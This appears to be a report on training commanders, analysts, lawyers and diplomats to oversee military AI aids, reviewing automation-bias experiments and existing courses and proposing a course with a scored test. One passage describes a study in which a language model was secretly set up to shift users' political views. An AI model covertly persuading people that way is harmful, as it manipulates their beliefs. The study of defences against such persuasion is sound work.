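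The finding on algorithm aversion is much weaker. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. But correct advice made up only about half of those trials, so a 45% rate would mean that cadets rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. That is hard to believe of people who were right 77% of the time in practice. The count probably includes everyone who already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. The experiment therefore does not show whether cadets are too reluctant to accept good advice.

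### Why the cadets' training may not explain the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and on high-stakes decisions made the cadets harder to mislead, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. Their explanation is plausible, but several others fit the same results.

West Point selects its students rather than admitting them at random, and cadets know they may one day make such decisions in combat, so they may have taken the task more seriously. Of the 529 cadets the researchers contacted, 236 completed the survey, in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of a course grade. These volunteers may have been more enthusiastic about AI, or more diligent, than their classmates. The public took the test in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT was released that November, while the cadets took it in 2025, after many people had seen a chatbot confidently give a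 wrong answer.

The cadets were also much better than the public at recognising aircraft. A score of 52% is hardly better than guessing between two options, and a person who is guessing has good reason to listen to any adviser. In the nine-country study, people who were good at the task changed their answers less and paid more attention to how well the AI had been tested. The cadets differed from the public in the same two ways.

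The researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and AI background, and cadets still followed wrong advice less often. Skill at the task is therefore unlikely to account for the whole difference. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment leaves part of the skill difference in the result. The same analysis found no significant link between a person's AI background and following wrong advice. If teaching about AI had protected the cadets, one might expect people in either group who knew more about AI to have done better. However, the effect may have been too small to detect, or the relationship may not be linear, as in the earlier study.

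Trainers need not make learners dislike AI to get them to check it. In the study, cadets were more likely than the public to see benefits in AI, but they tended to disagree that it is more accurate than humans, whereas the public tended to agree. To find out whether training causes this difference, an academy could randomly assign half of a year's cadets to take the AI lessons in the first term, then test everyone before the other half take theirs.

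### Telling people that a system can fail

Researchers have varied the training, or at least the instructions, in other settings. The simplest method is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong and that the aircraft's instruments were always accurate.

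The aid gave six recommendations that the instruments contradicted. On average, students followed 3.9 of the six, and only one student followed none. Students thought, on average, that the aid gave correct directions 82% of the time, while the true figure was 94%. A lecture on the aid's error rate would therefore not have corrected their tendency to follow it over their instruments. The experiment had no group that used the aid without a warning, so the warning may still have prevented some errors.

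Mosier and colleagues (2001) found the same resistance to instruction in professional aircrews. They gave some crews explicit training about automation bias and gave some a display that prompted them to verify the automation's output. Neither measure had a detectable effect on the crews' errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

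*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports more encouraging results. In the study, 3,208 Americans talked to a language model that was secretly set up to change their political views. Some first read a few sentences warning that such models can sound confident but be wrong, that people can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present only one side. Opinions moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale without the warning, and the warning reduced that shift by 48%. Telling people exactly which way the model would argue worked no better than the general warning.

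The two sets of results may differ because the tasks were different. A person arguing with a chatbot about housing can resist it by thinking about the argument. The students in the simulator had to steer, follow a map and watch four gauges at once, and to resist the aid, they had to look at the right gauge in time. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. A warning may therefore help a staff officer reading a model's summary at a desk more than it helps an air defence supervisor with 15 seconds to decide.

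The evidence has gaps even for the staff officer. Orchinik and Rand measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so the effect could have faded by the next day. The model was trying to persuade every participant, so the warning was always accurate. The experiment therefore cannot show whether warned participants became better at telling good arguments from bad ones or just harder to persuade, like the learner after course A. Warned participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly, which is mildly reassuring. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

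### Letting learners meet failures during training

Experiencing a failure seems to change behaviour more than being warned about it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check all of this by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

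All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for one group. For the other group, it gave no alarm for two of ten faults, and the experimenter afterwards told those students how well they had detected the faults. Both groups then used the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

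| | Students who had only heard about failures | Students who had met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |

People trained with failures did much better the first time the system missed a fault. By the second time, the other group had caught up, because they had now experienced a missed alarm too. People learn this lesson from their first real failure even without training, but training lets them learn it in the classroom instead. This is a strong argument for paying to train a unit that selects targets, since its first real failure may be an attack on the wrong vehicle.

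The benefit did not extend to the wrong diagnosis. About the same proportion of students in each group ordered the wrong repair, 74% overall. Training with missed alarms had taught students to watch for faults the aid did not report, but not to doubt the diagnoses it gave. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check more often when the aid reported nothing.

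A trainer should therefore demonstrate each kind of failure separately. Analysts who have seen the software flag a tractor as a launcher may become more careful about its flags but still never look for launchers it missed. They also need to see a missed launcher, an outdated database entry and a mistranslated intercept, each hidden among correct outputs.

Looking at the right evidence is not always enough. About one in five of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to disprove the diagnosis. Trainers should ask learners what a piece of evidence means for the recommendation, not just whether they have opened it.

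These experiments are small. The 18% is two people out of eleven, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, although a gap as large as the first one is unlikely to be chance. The test came right after the training, and nobody checked whether the students were still careful a month later. The training also combined the failures with feedback, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the benefit.

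This evidence conflicts less with the 2010 review than it first appears to, and Dietrich Manzey co-wrote both. The review is right that training did not prevent the bias, since some students still missed faults after experiencing failures of the aid. But training can be worthwhile even if it doesn't fully prevent the bias. The review also found that simple practice does not cure complacency, which makes sense if people practice with an aid that always works.

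Showing learners too many failures could also do harm. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found that an aid's failures affected people's later behaviour more strongly than its successes. A class that watched the launcher software fail for an hour might leave believing it is useless. Bahner and colleagues partly avoided this risk by having the aid miss two faults in ten during training and two in fourteen during the test. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a trainer cannot match the real rate, because nobody would see a failure. It would then be sensible to tell learners the real rate afterwards and to mark them down for rejecting correct nominations.

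### Holding people accountable

Armed forces already rely on a different method, which is to hold an officer accountable for the decision. Accountability reduces many errors in other kinds of judgment, according to *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. The paper introduces two experiments on automation, one with students and one with commercial pilots, that tested whether accountability also makes people check a machine.

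Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. The effect depends on what people have to answer for. By extension, an analyst who must explain any wrong nomination has a reason to check, but a superior who asks only how many files are left in the queue discourages checking.

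The results for professionals were less clear. Making airline pilots accountable in a flight simulator did not significantly change their performance (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998). Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found that pattern only by going back through the results, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

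The difference may be partly because professional pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so another reminder adds little. The same is probably true of a commander who signs for a strike. It may be less true of the analyst three steps earlier, whose name might not appear in the file. Recording who accepted the label could therefore be more useful than another briefing on command responsibility. Feeling responsible also will not help an analyst whose file omits the liaison officer's note.

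### Short lessons on how AI works

Most AI courses teach how the technology works, in the hope that people will then make better decisions. Studies of such lessons often don't measure those decisions. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared interactive simulations with static lessons and asked people to rate their own AI literacy. After an interactive lesson on language models, the average rating rose from 3.56 to 3.77. Ratings also rose after the static version, and on one topic they rose slightly in a control group that had no AI tutorial. People can feel more knowledgeable without learning anything, so self-ratings are not good evidence that a course worked.

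In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned by playing the part of a language model in training. They scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, against 51.4 for a control group, and the largest gain was in understanding data. But they scored no higher than the control group on recognising persuasion by an AI or dealing with its influence. Knowing how developers build a model and noticing its effect on oneself appear to be separate skills, and an overseer needs the second at least as much as the first.

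Chiang and Yin (2022) measured how training affects decisions by randomly giving members of the public different short tutorials on machine learning before a task in which a model gave advice. An interactive tutorial about that specific model helped people who were good at the task rely less on the model when they could do better themselves. None of the tutorials changed how much the weaker participants relied on it. This fits the results on aircraft recognition. An analyst needs to know what a launcher looks like to reject a wrong label, and knowing how neural networks work doesn't help much with that.

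Subject expertise can also make people reject good advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When both groups saw only the AI's answer, the tutors were wrong on about 21% of the questions the AI got right, compared with 13% for the others. When the AI also gave written reasons, the two groups no longer differed significantly. An experienced imagery analyst may likewise need practice in noticing when the software is right, particularly if the rest of the course has covered only the software's mistakes.

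### Comparing the methods

| Method | Effect on decisions | How long it lasted | Transfer to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lectures and warnings | Halved the effect of political persuasion, but did not stop warned students from following wrong advice, and had no detectable effect on aircrews | Measured only straight after the warning | Similar effects across housing policy and 15 other political questions; untested on targeting |
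| Demonstrated failures | Far fewer people missed the first silent fault | Measured for up to 100 minutes | None from missed alarms to wrong diagnoses, even with the same aid |
| Practice with feedback | Not tested separately; people who did well in practice changed their answers less | Unknown | Unknown |
| Accountability | Less automation bias among students, no significant effect among pilots | Measured only during the task | Uncertain, since the effect did not carry over from students to pilots |

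On this evidence, a trainer should spend most of the available time showing learners failures, with feedback, on the system they will use. This is the only approach here that greatly reduced a dangerous error. Its main weakness is that the benefit is specific to one kind of failure, so the trainer should demonstrate other kinds too. A short talk is still necessary, because learners have to know what a detection score is before they can interpret a failure. The talk also takes little time, so a unit can repeat the warning at the start of each shift instead of relying on people to remember it from a course. The case for accountability is weaker, but recording who accepted a nomination and why takes little effort and helps investigators even if it doesn't improve judgment.

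The case for practice with feedback rests more on common sense than on these experiments. People can hardly learn to tell right nominations from wrong ones if they never find out which were which. In real operations analysts often don't find out, so classroom feedback may be the only feedback they get.

These experiments concern people who react to one recommendation at a time, as operators, analysts and some commanders do. None of them asked a procurement official to find the gap in a test report, a lawyer to decide whether an update needs a new review, or a legislator to question an assurance of human control. Those people usually have more time and fewer competing tasks, so a lecture might help them more than it helped the aircrews. It might also teach them just enough vocabulary to feel confident when a supplier answers their questions. Their teachers have to test this by giving them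 the actual task before and after the lesson, including some cases they should approve.

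## What existing training programmes teach and what they have measured

Armed forces and research institutes run many AI courses, but the organisers mostly publish how many people attended and whether they liked the course. Trainers can learn more from the syllabuses, which show who learns to question a system and who learns mainly to use one.

### Commanders and senior leaders

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has taught American commanders in two formats. The shorter is a three-day campus course called Artificial Intelligence for National Security Leaders. By April 2023 MIT had taught it to five groups, with leaders from every branch of the US military and some from NATO, according to MIT Better World's *Educating National Security Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*. The first half explains machine learning and how it can go wrong, including through deliberate manipulation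 by an enemy. From the middle of the second day, the course covers how participants can introduce the technology in their own units. Roberto Fernandez, one of its directors, said the aim was to create "smart consumers at the command level". Being a smart consumer includes sometimes rejecting a system, but MIT does not say whether the course's group exercises ever ask participants to do this.

The longer format was a six-week course for US Special Operations Command, which MIT moved online because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Petersen, in *A unique collaboration with US Special Operations Command*, reports roughly 300 participants and about 40 questions a week. That is about 240 questions in all, fewer than one per person, so many participants probably only listened. Participants heard that software can mislabel an image after changes too small for a person to see, and that a program trained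 to navigate traffic in ideal conditions can fail on roads with vandalised signs.

General Richard Clarke, who led SOCOM, told lawmakers he wanted staff to learn the Pentagon's AI principles "so that they could ask the right questions", according to Defense One's *SOCOM Members Got an All-Star Crash Course in AI*. This aim concerns oversight, but an officer could know every principle and still not think to ask whether a system had been tested in conditions such as snow.

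War colleges have even less time. Ward (2021) explains in *Educating Senior Service College Students on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* that the National War College in Washington has ten months for a master's degree, so adding a topic means dropping another. He proposed one or two lessons on AI with two objectives. Both begin with "understand", which an examiner cannot observe. Four of his six suggested discussion questions concern the technology's potential or competition with China. One asks how much leaders need to understand, and one asks which weakness or safety issue is most worrying. Ward also saw a case for a group exercise but warned that it would use scarce time. The college may have changed its teaching since then.

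Shorter courses have since spread beyond the elite schools. *Michigan National Guard Trains Senior Leaders to Harness Artificial Intelligence* (Breen, 2026) describes a three-day training in January 2026 that aimed to "demystify" AI for more than 40 senior leaders and prepare them to integrate it.

### Officers, analysts and other users

The best-documented programme is a pilot that MIT ran with the Department of the Air Force. Researchers followed 230 people from the Air and Space Forces over 18 months, according to MIT News' *Program teaches US Air Force personnel the fundamentals of AI*. They merged the Pentagon's six categories of AI role into three tracks, for leaders, developers and users, each lasting six to 12 months.

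MIT created two new courses for the leaders, including one in which teams spent three days working with robots and finished with a competition modelled on an escape room. The users mainly got self-paced online material that MIT had designed for a general audience. *MIT researchers develop AI education program for U.S. Air Force* (The Tech, 2023) reports that users disliked the lack of live contact and that only 63% of them finished, compared with 78% of the leaders and 76% of the developers. Users may also have had less control over their working hours, so the format may not explain the whole gap. The analyst who accepts or rejects a label belongs in the users' track, which got the least tailored teaching. People in all three tracks asked for more military examples.

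Arizona State University helped the Army create a seminar for experienced intelligence specialists at Fort Huachuca. *Developing AI and machine learning literacy in the military*, an account from the university's Global Security Initiative, describes a professor's lecture followed by small-group work with data scientists. Each group then presents an intelligence task that could benefit from AI. Asking each group to also name a task that should not use AI, and explain why, would take little extra time. The university's account does not report the seminar's length, the number of students or any evaluation.

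The Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth goes furthest in having officers build AI tools. *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) describes a 48-hour elective that 130 students took in 2026. Nearly two-thirds had little or no experience of using AI in operations. The students learned how developers build and train language models, then built agents to solve problems in their next units. Victor Simukonda, a lieutenant colonel in the Zambian army, built one to help soldiers understand military doctrine.

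An instructor said every student met the learning objectives. A finished agent is better evidence of learning than student satisfaction, because it proves that the student can do something new. But the college has not said how often the agents answer correctly, or whether the students who built them can spot wrong answers. The college expects the number of officers leaving with AI skills to nearly triple next year.

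According to West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, every new cadet from the Class of 2029 onwards takes AI105, an introduction to computing, cyberspace and AI. That class arrived in the summer of 2025, so AI105 cannot explain why West Point cadets resisted wrong advice in the May 2025 experiment. In a later compulsory course, cadets use generative AI in projects, and electives cover programming, data engineering and building models. The academy's AI task force is responsible for defining what cadets should know and be able to do at graduation, and until it does, nobody can test whether the courses are achieving it.

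Test crews may need oversight training more than any other military personnel, since commanders and officials will rely on their findings. *Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator* (Epperly and Rodriguez, 2025) describes a two-week workshop that the Air Force and MIT gave 40 students, pilots and technicians in August 2025. Even this workshop's stated purpose was to prepare testers to "lead the integration" of AI.

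### Training for the Pentagon's chat tools

The largest programme accompanies GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models, which opened in December 2025. By June 2026 the portal had 1.5 million users, and 50,000 people had signed up for training, with more on a waiting list, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The ratio of one sign-up for every 30 users does not show how many are untrained, because others may have learned from recorded lessons or at home. Staff had also created more than 100,000 agents, about two for each person signed up for training.

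The Department of War says the sessions are meant to "build confidence in using AI". Confidence is a poor goal by itself, because a user can be confident about a false summary. The portal reminds users to double-check everything, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Few people can follow this advice literally. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the example of a report to Congress that takes five hours with AI instead of 200. Checking every sentence against its source could use up much of the time saved. Users need to learn which statements to check first, such as numbers, names and anything that would change a decision.

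Michael also compared the rules for AI with the department's rules for web browsers, which prohibit certain searches. Such rules can stop someone from entering secret material, but they don't help anyone notice an invented figure in a draft.

Staff want to learn. A 2026 workshop at Tinker Air Force Base filled its rooms past capacity, including for sessions on prompts, agents and model behaviour (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*). By September the department was offering free live and recorded training for each tool on the portal (Air Force Personnel Center, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Some teachers stress caution. Colonel Kelly Ihme, who by mid-2025 was running about two workshops a month for National Guard units, tells people to "trust but verify", according to NGAUS, the Guard's association.

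### Diplomats, lawyers and legislators

Courses for people who write or apply the rules are very different. The Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) ran a two-day course in May 2026 for diplomats, lawyers, military staff and others. According to SIPRI, this was the second edition of the course, which had first run in 2025.

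The Asser Institute's *Military AI* course has nine modules, which take seven hours and 45 minutes in total. Two of them, lasting 90 minutes in all, cover the technology. The rest cover the law of attack, targeting, legal reviews, accountability, ethics and negotiations. Ninety minutes is enough to explain a false-flag rate, but probably not for learners to practise using one. The case study on targeting or the hour on legal reviews could include a test report for participants to mark. Participants receive a certificate for completing the course, and the institute publishes comments from past participants but no test results.

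The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) reaches a wider range of countries. In June 2026 it brought 33 women diplomats, from 32 countries and one regional organisation, to Geneva for a week. UNIDIR (2026) lists sessions on the technology and its biases, humanitarian law and military uses, along with exercises on governance problems. Speakers offered perspectives from Africa, the Asia-Pacific region, Latin America and Europe. Such courses matter most to diplomats from small states, who may have no AI specialist to consult when a negotiator proposes new wording. UNIDIR reports "overwhelmingly positive feedback" but no assessment of what the diplomats could do afterwards.

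UNIDIR also teaches a two-week, six-module orientation course on disarmament. It points out that diplomats in Geneva have to learn about military AI alongside outer space security, conventional arms control and biological weapons. A diplomat with that workload might have only a few hours a year for AI.

Legislators can also draw on written research, such as a Congressional Research Service brief on AI and the size of the US armed forces. According to the brief, AI may create demand for staff to monitor algorithms, and work on governance, cybersecurity and technical support could offset some of the savings in personnel. That would help a committee question a promise to cut posts. But reading a brief doesn't give legislators practice in questioning a witness who offers a vague assurance of human control.

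### The Pentagon's missing list of trainees

A department has to know who needs training before it can plan it. After GAO found gaps in the Pentagon's records of its AI workforce, the department promised in August 2024 to mark AI jobs in its personnel databases by September 2026 and to finish setting up a way to identify the workforce by the end of March 2027. It said that marking the jobs needed more money.

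GAO had received no further information by September 2025. The first deadline has now passed, so a congressional committee could ask for the result. The Pentagon's plans also still used overlapping labels such as "digital talent" and "innovation workforce", which makes it hard to count the same people consistently.

GAO's audit concerns posts that require AI skills, such as those of computer scientists, so even a complete list of them would leave out many overseers. A brigade commander who approves nominations from Maven, for example, might not appear on it. The Pentagon would need a second list, of people who approve or rely on AI systems, to know whether they had been trained.

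GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that some officials at federal agencies had difficulty getting data scientists and other experts to evaluate contractors' proposals, and that the agencies did not regularly collect and share lessons from earlier purchases. Defence buyers who also lack expert help will have to spot more of the gaps in a supplier's claims themselves.

### What the organisers measured

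The evidence from all these programmes gets thinner as it gets closer to the decisions that matter.

| What organisers could measure | What they have reported |
|---|---|
| Attendance and completion | Numbers for most courses; completion rates of 63% to 78% for the Air Force pilot |
| Satisfaction | Questionnaires and interviews in the Air Force pilot; favourable comments about several other courses |
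| Knowledge | No test scores; MIT planned to add knowledge checks after the Air Force pilot |
| Behaviour in a realistic task | Agents built at the staff college, without published scores |
| Later decisions at work | Nothing found |

MIT News reported that the Air Force pilot was "effective and well-received". The surveys asked about difficulty, ease of use, interest, relevance to people's work and comfort with the teaching methods. Answers to those questions can show that learners liked a course, but not that they would catch more wrong nominations. The lead researcher also said that leaders who had doubted the value of AI training came to support it. This finding goes beyond satisfaction, and it matters because leaders decide whether their staff can attend.

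Satisfaction scores can also be misleading if unhappy learners drop out. If 100 learners started a course, 63 finished, and 57 of those said they liked it, the organisers could truthfully report 90% satisfaction, but they would know of only 57 satisfied people among the original 100. The MIT researchers reduced this problem by sending questionnaires throughout the pilot, but participation in the study fell over time.

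Participants may also praise a course for reasons other than learning to judge AI. Lieutenant General Brian Robinson, who led the Air Force's training command, liked the group exercises in MIT's three-day course because they made him apply what he had learned and because "the networking aspect is key". Good contacts could help a commander find an adviser, but they do not show that the commander can tell a good test report from a bad one.

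Better evidence need not be expensive, because many courses have more applicants than places. The Air Force and MIT received over 1,400 applications for a leaders' course in 2022 and chose 200 people (DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, 2022). UNIDIR had more than 200 applicants for its 33 places. Organisers often want a mix of ranks or countries, but they could fill some places by lottery among equally suitable applicants. They could then ask everyone in the draw, whether or not they won a place, to judge the same target nominations. The Pentagon could similarly compare people who had just finished GenAI.mil training with people still waiting for it.

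### Do the courses teach adoption more than oversight?

Critics often say that courses prepare people to adopt AI but not to supervise it. NPSGlobal's policy brief *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* argues that states should go beyond generic training and build the capacity for judgment, evaluation and supervision.

The criticism applies to many American military courses. In Fort Huachuca's exercise, participants look only for new uses of AI, the staff college has every student build an agent, and about half of MIT's three-day course covers introducing AI into a unit. Military leadership also promotes adoption. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all personnel to use AI every day and called it "your teammate". The Navy's technology office announced free training in a memo on accelerating adoption, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Navy*. Instructors whose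 superiors count users have little reason to measure how often those users reject bad answers.

Some courses do teach the limits of AI. The special operations course spent time on errors and ethics, and MIT's three-day course teaches the technology's weaknesses before it turns to adoption. Still, many officers practise with AI but learn little about challenging it. In The Hague and Geneva, lawyers and diplomats study mainly law and governance. They spend little time on how the systems behave and get little practice in assessing evidence about them.

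Some courses have two aims. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, for example, says its robot course should help personnel critically assess machine learning and build trust in it. Both aims are reasonable if trust rises only for systems that deserve it. But a questionnaire that asks people whether they trust AI more after the course would also count unwarranted trust as a success.

The organisers reply that people who never use a system cannot judge it. Timothy Williams, who teaches the staff college elective, compares AI to a rifle, which soldiers learn to take apart and to fix when it jams. In an article by the training company Data Society, Evangelista of West Point similarly argues that cadets should use AI more, while learning when to use it and what its limits are.

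Hands-on use can teach officers a good deal, especially about language models. An officer who asks a model the same question twice and gets two different answers learns that its output varies, which a lecture might not get across. But experience with a chat tool teaches little about how a loitering weapon behaves in snow. Frequent use also doesn't reliably expose errors. Glassman, a Pentagon official who had used GenAI.mil daily for five months, told DefenseScoop (2026) that he could not recall once regretting it. The tool may have served him well, but he could have said the same if he had never noticed its mistakes. Laboratory experiments on automated aids suggest that people check less when their experience has been smooth.

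The staff college course falls short of its own comparison with rifle training, in which soldiers fire at targets and someone counts the hits. The college could test its agents in a similar way by having each student try a classmate's agent on 50 questions with known answers, then tell the class whether a commander should rely on it.

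## Building a short course and testing whether it worked

Trainers who want better evidence than satisfaction scores have to design the test along with the lessons. No academy teaches the two-day course proposed below, and nobody has tested it as a whole, although experiments support several of its parts. It would suit about 24 commanders, lawyers and legislative staff, working in mixed groups of six.

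### A two-day course

| Session | Hours | Exercise | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Day one** | | | |
| One target, from detection to strike | 0.5 | Mark on a chart where each learner could stop the attack | People need different knowledge for different decisions |
| Scores, base rates and thresholds | 1.5 | Work out how many flags are right near a missile base and in a rural district, then choose a threshold for each | Learners can't interpret an error until they know what a score is |
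| Labels and sources | 1 | Label ten photographs, then count the independent sources in the truck's file | Copied reports can look like agreement |
| Failures, one kind at a time | 2 | Judge 30 cases and get the answer after each | People who met failures in training missed far fewer later |
| Test reports | 1 | Mark two invented reports, one of which does cover the planned use | West Point cadets gave more weight to advisers described as well tested |
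| **Day two** | | | |
| Machine-written summaries | 1 | Trace each statement to its source, then look for what is missing | Good writing is no guide to accuracy |
| Limits on an autonomous weapon | 1.5 | Set limits for a two-hour search, then find out what changed | People make most of the decision before launch |
| Review under pressure | 1 | Check 20 nominations, at 20 seconds or three minutes each | More time does not reveal an error that the file leaves out |
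| A strike and a hearing | 1.5 | Decide on a strike, then answer a committee's questions | Each profession relies on the others' answers |
| Final test | 1 | Review 40 nominations | Learners' opinions of a course don't show what they can do |

Practice with failures gets the most time because it was the only method that greatly reduced a dangerous error in the experiments on automated aids. In that session, the software is right in 22 of the 30 cases. The other eight are two false flags, two missed launchers, two outdated database entries and two mistranslated intercepts. The failures vary because people who have met one kind don't necessarily look for another.

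Learners also need to see cases where the software is right. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that an earlier course on AI-generated faces led people to call more images fake. The course's researchers thought this was probably because the training had included no real images. The evidence for giving learners the answer after every case is stronger. In four experiments with games about fake news, *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation* found that exercises with feedback helped players tell real news from false, mainly by helping them recognise real news.

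After each failure, the trainer should say that a warning sign is a reason to check a nomination, not proof that it is wrong. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a similar reminder in an experiment with 749 American adults. Some learned the persuasion tricks common in false claims, and some of them were also told that a trick does not make a claim false. The full briefing did not significantly improve their judgment overall, though it helped with unfamiliar claims. Belief in true claims held steady with or without the reminder. People may therefore not need it, but it takes only one sentence to include.

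In the last exercise before the test, a commander in each group has ten minutes to decide on a strike with a lawyer's advice. The legislative staff then question them both in a hearing. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* lists six things that a person needs in order to control an AI system: freedom to choose among the options, the ability to change what the system does, time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. These make a good agenda for the hearing, and the questioners should ask for evidence of each, such as a log of when the commander opened the file.

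If only half a day is available, the trainer could spend 45 minutes on scores and base rates and keep the full two hours of practice with failures. The remaining 75 minutes would go to one exercise that fits the learners' work: the weapon's limits for commanders, the test reports for lawyers, or the hearing for legislative staff. The other sessions would be cut, and learners would take the tests online on other days. The labelling exercise is the hardest to give up, but a trainer can explain in five minutes that people disagree about labels, while learning to catch errors takes practice.

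### The 40 nominations

In the main assessment, each learner reviews 40 invented target nominations, 8 of them wrong, and accepts or rejects each one. The trainer does not tell learners how many are wrong. They take the assessment in the week before the course, at the end of it and some months later, with new nominations each time.

Every wrong nomination needs a flaw that a careful reviewer could find, or the test will measure luck. In four of the eight, the flaw is in the main file. For example, a photograph may be older than the report it supposedly confirms. In the other four, the flaw is in a folder of original recordings and notes that learners have to choose to open.

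Some of the correct nominations should contain harmless oddities, such as a misspelt village name, so that nobody can do well by rejecting every untidy file. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to teach American intelligence analysts to recognise AI-generated images. They included real photographs with compression faults to show that a fault does not prove an image is fake.

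Suppose that before the course, a learner rejects 3 of the 8 wrong nominations and 2 of the 32 right ones. The table compares two ways this learner might perform afterwards, labelled learner A and learner B.

| | Wrong nominations rejected (of 8) | Right nominations rejected (of 32) | Correct decisions (of 40) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 3 (38%) | 2 (6%) | 33 | 1.2 |
| Learner A, afterwards | 6 (75%) | 3 (9%) | 35 | 2.0 |
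| Learner B, afterwards | 6 (75%) | 18 (56%) | 20 | 0.5 |

A and B each catch six wrong nominations, but A rejects nine files to do it and B rejects 24. B has become suspicious of nominations in general, and only a quarter of B's rejections are correct. Picking files at random would do almost as well, since a fifth of all the nominations are wrong.

The last column gives d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal-detection theory of how well someone tells wrong nominations from right ones, whatever their general readiness to reject; zero means they cannot tell them apart at all. The formula is:

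d′ = z(share of wrong nominations rejected) − z(share of right nominations rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, which the spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV calculates. For learner A, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.094) is −1.32, so d′ is 0.67 + 1.32, or about 2.0. B's d′ falls from 1.2 to 0.5, so B became worse at telling the two kinds apart on this test.

The formula fails if a learner rejects all or none of either kind, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total. A trainer should apply it to every learner's counts. It changes the three scores above to about 1.2, 1.8 and 0.4.

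The number of correct decisions is a poor substitute for d′, because someone who accepted all 40 nominations would get 32 right, only one fewer than the learner managed before the course. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people's scores for relying appropriately on an AI's advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when the advice was displayed in more detail, but they did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. Their scores rose because they followed the advice more often, and it was right three-quarters of the time.

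A trainer should still report both rejection rates alongside d′, because d′ does not reflect which mistake does more harm. The test covers only the software's nominations, so it cannot show whether learners look for launchers the software missed. Lawyers and legislative staff need a second task closer to their own work, such as identifying which two of four test reports cover the planned use.

### Making the result trustworthy

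Learners may improve just because they have already reviewed 40 files. Suppose the class's average d′ rises from 1.2 to 1.8, while people on the waiting list, who took both tests without the course, go from 1.2 to 1.5. The course then accounts for only 0.3 of the class's 0.6 gain. If more people apply than there are places, a lottery can decide who waits. Comparing the class with some other unit would give much weaker evidence, for the same reason that the West Point experiment could not show the effect of the cadets' training.

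Three tests require three sets of nominations, and one set may turn out easier than the others, so a third of the learners should start with each set. Research on Bad News, an online game that teaches people to recognise misinformation, shows why. In a study of 1,002 people in India, players became better at telling true headlines from false ones, but everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set after it. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the study with 150 people, swapped the two sets for about half of them, and found no significant improvement. Uneven headlines may not fully explain the difference between the studies, since even those who saw the sets in the original order did not improve significantly. Each set also contained only two true headlines, too few to measure reliably how often a person rejects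 true ones.

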